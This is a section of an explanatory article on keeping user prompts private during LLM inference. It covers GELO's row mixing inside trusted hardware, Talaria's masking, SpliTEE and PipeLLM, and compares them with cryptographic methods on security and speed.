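### Mixing the rows inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation so that the machine's operator can't read it. Some data-centre graphics cards offer one, but many older cards don't. GELO, by Belikov and Fedotov, is for data centres with a few protected cards and many ordinary ones. The protected card takes the place of the user's device, and the ordinary cards act as the server.

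GELO mixes the rows of different tokens instead of the numbers within each row. Write H for the grid of activations and A for a secret matrix. The protected card sends AH, an ordinary card multiplies it by the weights W, and the protected card removes A from the result:

A⁻¹( (AH)W ) = HW

Suppose the batch has two rows, (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and the protected card sends their sum and difference, (1.8, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.6). A layer that doubles the second number returns (1.8, 1.2) and (−0.2, 1.2). Half the sum of these rows is (0.8, 1.2) and half their difference is (1, 0), which are the correct results. Because A and the weights multiply the batch from opposite sides, the server can use the public weights unchanged. The protected card can also choose a new A for every batch, so learning the secret for one batch doesn't help with the next.

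The trick works only for matrix multiplication, so the protected card has to compute the nonlinear functions. GELO sends out only the multiplications in attention, and none from the first few layers or the last one. In Llama-3-8B, attention has only about a fifth of each block's weights, so the protected card would still do most of the computation.

To read the batch, an attacker has to separate the mixed rows. Belikov and Fedotov tried standard separation methods on activations from Llama-2 7B and scored each recovered row by its similarity to the true one, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With little or no added protection, the best method had a median similarity of 0.42 to 0.53. In larger batches with weak protection, the best 5% of rows scored at least 0.97.

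GELO therefore adds random "shield" rows to the batch, about 5% of the total and up to ten times as long as the real ones. With the longest shield rows, 95% of recovered rows had a similarity below 0.28. Knowing some true rows in advance didn't help an attacker much in recovering the others until the attacker knew most of the batch. A trained network could partly detect which texts had contributed to a batch when the shield rows were weak, but it did worse when they were stronger.

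An attacker may not need to separate the rows, though. Each original row is still a weighted sum of the mixed rows, so an attacker with the public weights could, in principle, check whether a guessed activation fits the batch without finding A. This works if the batch has fewer rows than each row has numbers. Shield rows don't prevent it, and the separation tests don't measure it. Batches of more than 4,096 rows would remove the problem for Llama-2 7B, but large batches make GELO slower.

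In a test of the multiplications alone, GELO took 20% to 33% longer than sending undisguised data for batches of 64 to 4,096 rows, and 50% longer for 8,192. A prototype that processed whole prompts handled only 669 tokens per second with three ordinary helper cards, compared with 3,679 when one card did everything. Moving data between the cards took most of the time, while the helpers' multiplications accounted for less than 2% of the accumulated time for remote calls. Belikov and Fedotov attribute the slowdown to unoptimised software.

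The designs also differ in what the user has to keep secret or take on trust.

| Design | What is secret | How often it changes | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConjFormer | Rotations, fine-tuned table and output head | With each new upload of the blocks | Own storage of the key |
| AloePri | Token mapping and matrices | With each new upload of the model | Own storage of the key |
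| Cascade | No key; each party lacks some rows | No key to change | That the parties don't pool their rows |
| GELO | Mixing matrix and shield rows | Every batch | The protected card and its software |

### Masks that leave the output unchanged

Talaria, by Huang and colleagues, also divides the work between protected and ordinary hardware. Operations that need no model weights run inside a protected virtual machine. For the rest, the virtual machine masks the data, the provider's GPUs multiply it by the weights, and the virtual machine removes the masks. The output is identical to the original model's. In attacks on the data that the GPUs receive, token recovery fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

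Talaria's users still have to trust the maker of the protected hardware and the software inside the virtual machine. A flaw in the hardware or software could expose the prompt directly, regardless of the masks. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that known flaws in such hardware, as well as differences in timing and resource use, can reveal sensitive details. Belikov and Fedotov explicitly exclude these leaks from their analysis of GELO.

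SpliTEE, a design from September 2026, combines trusted hardware with random noise. Its users have to trust the hardware and judge whether the noise is strong enough. As in designs that use noise alone, stronger noise tends to improve privacy but make answers worse.

A user who trusts the hardware could also run the entire model inside it. Lin and colleagues cite PipeLLM, which does this on protected graphics cards and lowers throughput by less than 20% for models with 13 to 175 billion weights. Splitting the work makes sense mainly where protected cards are scarce, or where the provider and the user each need to keep something secret from the other.

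### Comparison with cryptography

Cryptographic methods protect activations without relying on special hardware or on known attacks failing. In secure multi-party computation, the device splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. For example, it could split 0.8 into 5.3 and −4.5. If both parties double their shares, they get 10.6 and −9.0, which add up to the correct 1.6. The parties can't recover the original number unless they combine their shares. In homomorphic encryption, a single server computes directly on encrypted numbers and never has the key.

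Both methods handle matrix multiplication much better than the nonlinear functions in the attention and feed-forward layers. Multi-party systems either exchange many extra messages to compute these functions or replace them with approximations that can reduce the model's accuracy.

In published results, these cryptographic methods are far slower than an ordinary split. Lin and colleagues cite a figure of about 8 minutes per token with LLaMA-7B for BumbleBee, which combines both methods. Cunningham's split took 0.12 seconds per token with Mistral 7B, about 4,000 times faster, though on different hardware. PermLLM took about 3 seconds per token for a 6-billion-weight model over a long-distance network, but it reached that speed partly by leaving the nonlinear functions without cryptographic protection. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade is up to 100 times faster than secure multi-party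 systems and sends less than 1/150 as much data. In October 2026, Roopa and Roopa still described latency as the main obstacle to using cryptographic methods with models as large as theirs.
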